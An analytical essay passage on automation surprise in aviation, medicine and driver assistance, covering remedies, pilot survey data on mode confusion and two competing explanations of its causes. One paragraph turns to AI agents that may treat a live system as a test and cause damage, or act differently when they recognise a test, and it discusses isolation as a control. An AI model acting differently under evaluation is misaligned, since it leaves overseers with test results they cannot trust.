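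The McCain's computer-assisted steering modes already required two people to confirm a transfer. Had that rule applied, the helmsman would have had to release the steering himself, and he would have known that he did not mean to. A second person helps most when confirming makes them look at their own part of the system. The pharmacist at UCSF was also a second person, but he approved an order that contained the number he was expecting.

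This remedy takes extra time and people, and it fails when one of the two cannot respond. The possibility of battle damage justified having a mode with one-person transfers, but not running the ship in it every day. Designers could keep the mode but make it harder to leave on, for instance by showing a conspicuous warning while it is active.

**Limits on what the automation may do.** Boeing's redesign of MCAS added such limits. Similarly, an ordering system could have a hard stop on extreme doses, and a driver-assistance system could refuse to run on unsuitable roads. Unlike checklists, these limits work even when the operator has completely misunderstood the situation. They also block some legitimate uses. A doctor occasionally needs an unusual dose, and some drivers would lose a function they use responsibly.

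A limit on automation can itself surprise operators. On flight 447 the automation disconnected as designed, leaving the crew to fly by hand without stall protection. Over 60% of the accidents the working group reviewed involved a manual flying error, and accidents with these errors also tended to involve a difficult change from automatic to manual control. So a designer who makes the automation stop also has to decide what the operator will be able to do next.

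Limits outside the software are particularly useful if the software itself can misjudge its situation. With AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, the person in charge may approve a long series of actions as routinely as the pharmacist approved orders. The software rather than the operator may also mistake the mode. Developers may try out an agent in an imitation of a real system, and its actions depend partly on whether it treats its surroundings as a test or as live use. If it mistakes a live system for a test, it may take a step that would be harmless in an exercise but does real damage. If it correctly identifies a test, it may act differently than it would in live use, which makes the result a poor guide. Asking the agent which situation it is in is a weak check because the answer rests on the same inference that may be wrong. Cutting off its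 access to real systems during a test does not depend on that inference, provided that someone has checked the separation.

### How common the surprises are

The table includes only events that ended badly, so it cannot show how often people misread automation and recover. Surveys of pilots fill part of this gap. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) analysed questionnaires that asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The first report on the same survey, *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts), estimated that each pilot had about three such surprises a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it.

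Albano and colleagues modelled their survey on the Dutch one and received answers from 145 Brazilian pilots, who reported an average of two mode confusions a year. A third had experienced none in the past year. When asked about the consequences, 81 reported no effect on the flight, 40 had corrected the vertical path, and 12 reported an unstabilised approach or a go-around. One reported an accident but gave no details.

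Both surveys relied on volunteers and memory, and they asked about slightly different things, so the similar rates may be partly luck. The surveys also miss any surprise the pilot never noticed. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of accidents and incidents, describes the same gap in older data. The FAA's 1996 team had found a lack of mode awareness in only 6% of the reports it studied, and suggested that people find it hard to report what they were not aware of. The true rate is therefore probably higher than the surveys indicate, although confusion that goes unnoticed on an ordinary flight probably had little effect.

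The evidence on whether experience helps pilots is mixed. Among the Brazilian pilots with fewer than 4,000 hours, 12% reported no mode confusion in the past year, compared with 53% of those with more than 12,000. Yet in the study by Mauro and colleagues, captains explained surprising events no better than first officers with a quarter of their experience. Experienced pilots may have learned what their aircraft usually does without learning why, which would help them until it did something unusual. They may also avoid the modes that trouble them, or be slower to admit confusion.

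The working group used only accidents whose final reports were available by July 2009, before investigators had finished investigating any accident in the table. Its sample is therefore independent of these cases, and it found the same kinds of problems. But it selected accidents in which control of the flight path played a part, so its percentages do not apply to airline accidents in general.

Its figure for mode errors is also uncertain. According to the main text, 27% of the accidents involved a mode selection error, which would be seven of the 26, but an appendix mentions only two. The group warned that investigators may lack the evidence to identify such errors, because a recorder does not show what a pilot intended. The figure is too weak to show how often mode errors cause accidents, though the interviews and voluntary reports leave little doubt that the errors continue.

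The working group also pointed out that aviation collects very little data on what goes right. Equipment malfunctions affected about 20% of the observed flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it. Pilots dealt with nearly all of this routinely, often using a checklist. People who learn about checklists mainly from accident reports therefore see few of the thousands of times a checklist worked.

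### Lost awareness or poor information

Researchers disagree about why these surprises happen. One explanation is that individual operators come to trust a reliable machine too much, stop checking it, and lose awareness of what it is doing. De Boer and Dekker cite a 2010 model by Parasuraman and Manzey as an example of this view. The practical lesson is to make people more resistant to complacency.

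The other explanation starts from what people knew and the signals they received. People fit incoming signals to their current understanding and are surprised when the signals no longer fit, and only then do they revise it. In a 2016 model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, the difficulties come from ambiguous information, gaps in knowledge and competing goals. The researchers recommend that crews practise with scenarios in which the information is unclear or contradictory.

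De Boer and Dekker tested the two models against the Dutch survey and found that the second fitted better on three counts:

- **Trust:** the first model predicts that even one surprise can sharply reduce trust in the system, but 59% of the pilots reported no change and only 9% a marked loss.
- **Discovery:** 89% had noticed the surprise themselves, whereas on de Boer and Dekker's reading the first model implies that an alarm or a colleague would usually be needed.
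- **Cause:** pilots blamed excessive trust or lack of situational awareness less often than other causes.

The first result is the strongest. Much of the second comes from the question itself, since a pilot who remembers asking what the aircraft was doing must have noticed something. The statistical tests do not help much, because they showed only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither model had predicted an even spread.

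The third result is the weakest. In 63% of the events, the pilots named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding, reasoning that aviation systems seldom fail. That is plausible for many of the answers, but they did not check each event. They also reported excessive trust as 12% of all 315 reasons, but malfunctions as a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, excessive trust is 21%, about the same as the 19% for lack of knowledge if that figure is also a share of events.

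The Brazilian results suggest the opposite about causes. Pilots most often named high workload and lack of situational or mode awareness, with 41 answers each, ahead of fatigue, lack of knowledge about modes, and malfunctions. Albano and colleagues concluded that human factors were the most prominent cause, citing the remedies pilots preferred. The most popular remedy, chosen by 35%, was monitoring the annunciator and making callouts, and only 14% chose better cockpit alerts. But the questionnaire favoured that conclusion, because three of the four remedies it offered concerned pilots and one concerned equipment.

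"Lack of awareness" is also a doubtful explanation of the cause, because it nearly repeats that the pilot was surprised. De Boer and Dekker make this objection to terms like "complacency" and "lost awareness" in general, and argue that they blame the operator without explaining anything. Dekker had defended that position for years before the survey, including in his study of flight 1951, so he was not a neutral judge of the two models. The objection is still sound for much of the accident data. The working group found that pilots had been "out of the control loop" in over half of the accidents it studied and overconfident in automation in about a quarter. But it took those judgements from the investigators' reports without re-examining the evidence, so the figures partly reflect which explanation investigators preferred.

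The accidents in the table do not all support the same explanation. The second explanation fits the UCSF nurse very well, because she noticed the problem, looked for more information and got a misleading answer. It also fits the first minute of flight 1951's descent, when everything the crew could see matched what they wanted. It explains Key Largo much less well, because McGee was looking for his phone and had taken in almost no information to interpret. Even there, the car had let him keep using Autopilot after many lapses, so his inattention does not settle what the remedy should be.

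The choice between the explanations matters most for training. If pilots fail because they stop checking, an airline should require more callouts and enforce them, but if they fail because they cannot interpret what they see, it should teach them how the modes behave and let them practise with confusing indications. The observers' accounts support the second approach, since crews who made every callout could still be confused, while those who anticipated the next mode did better.
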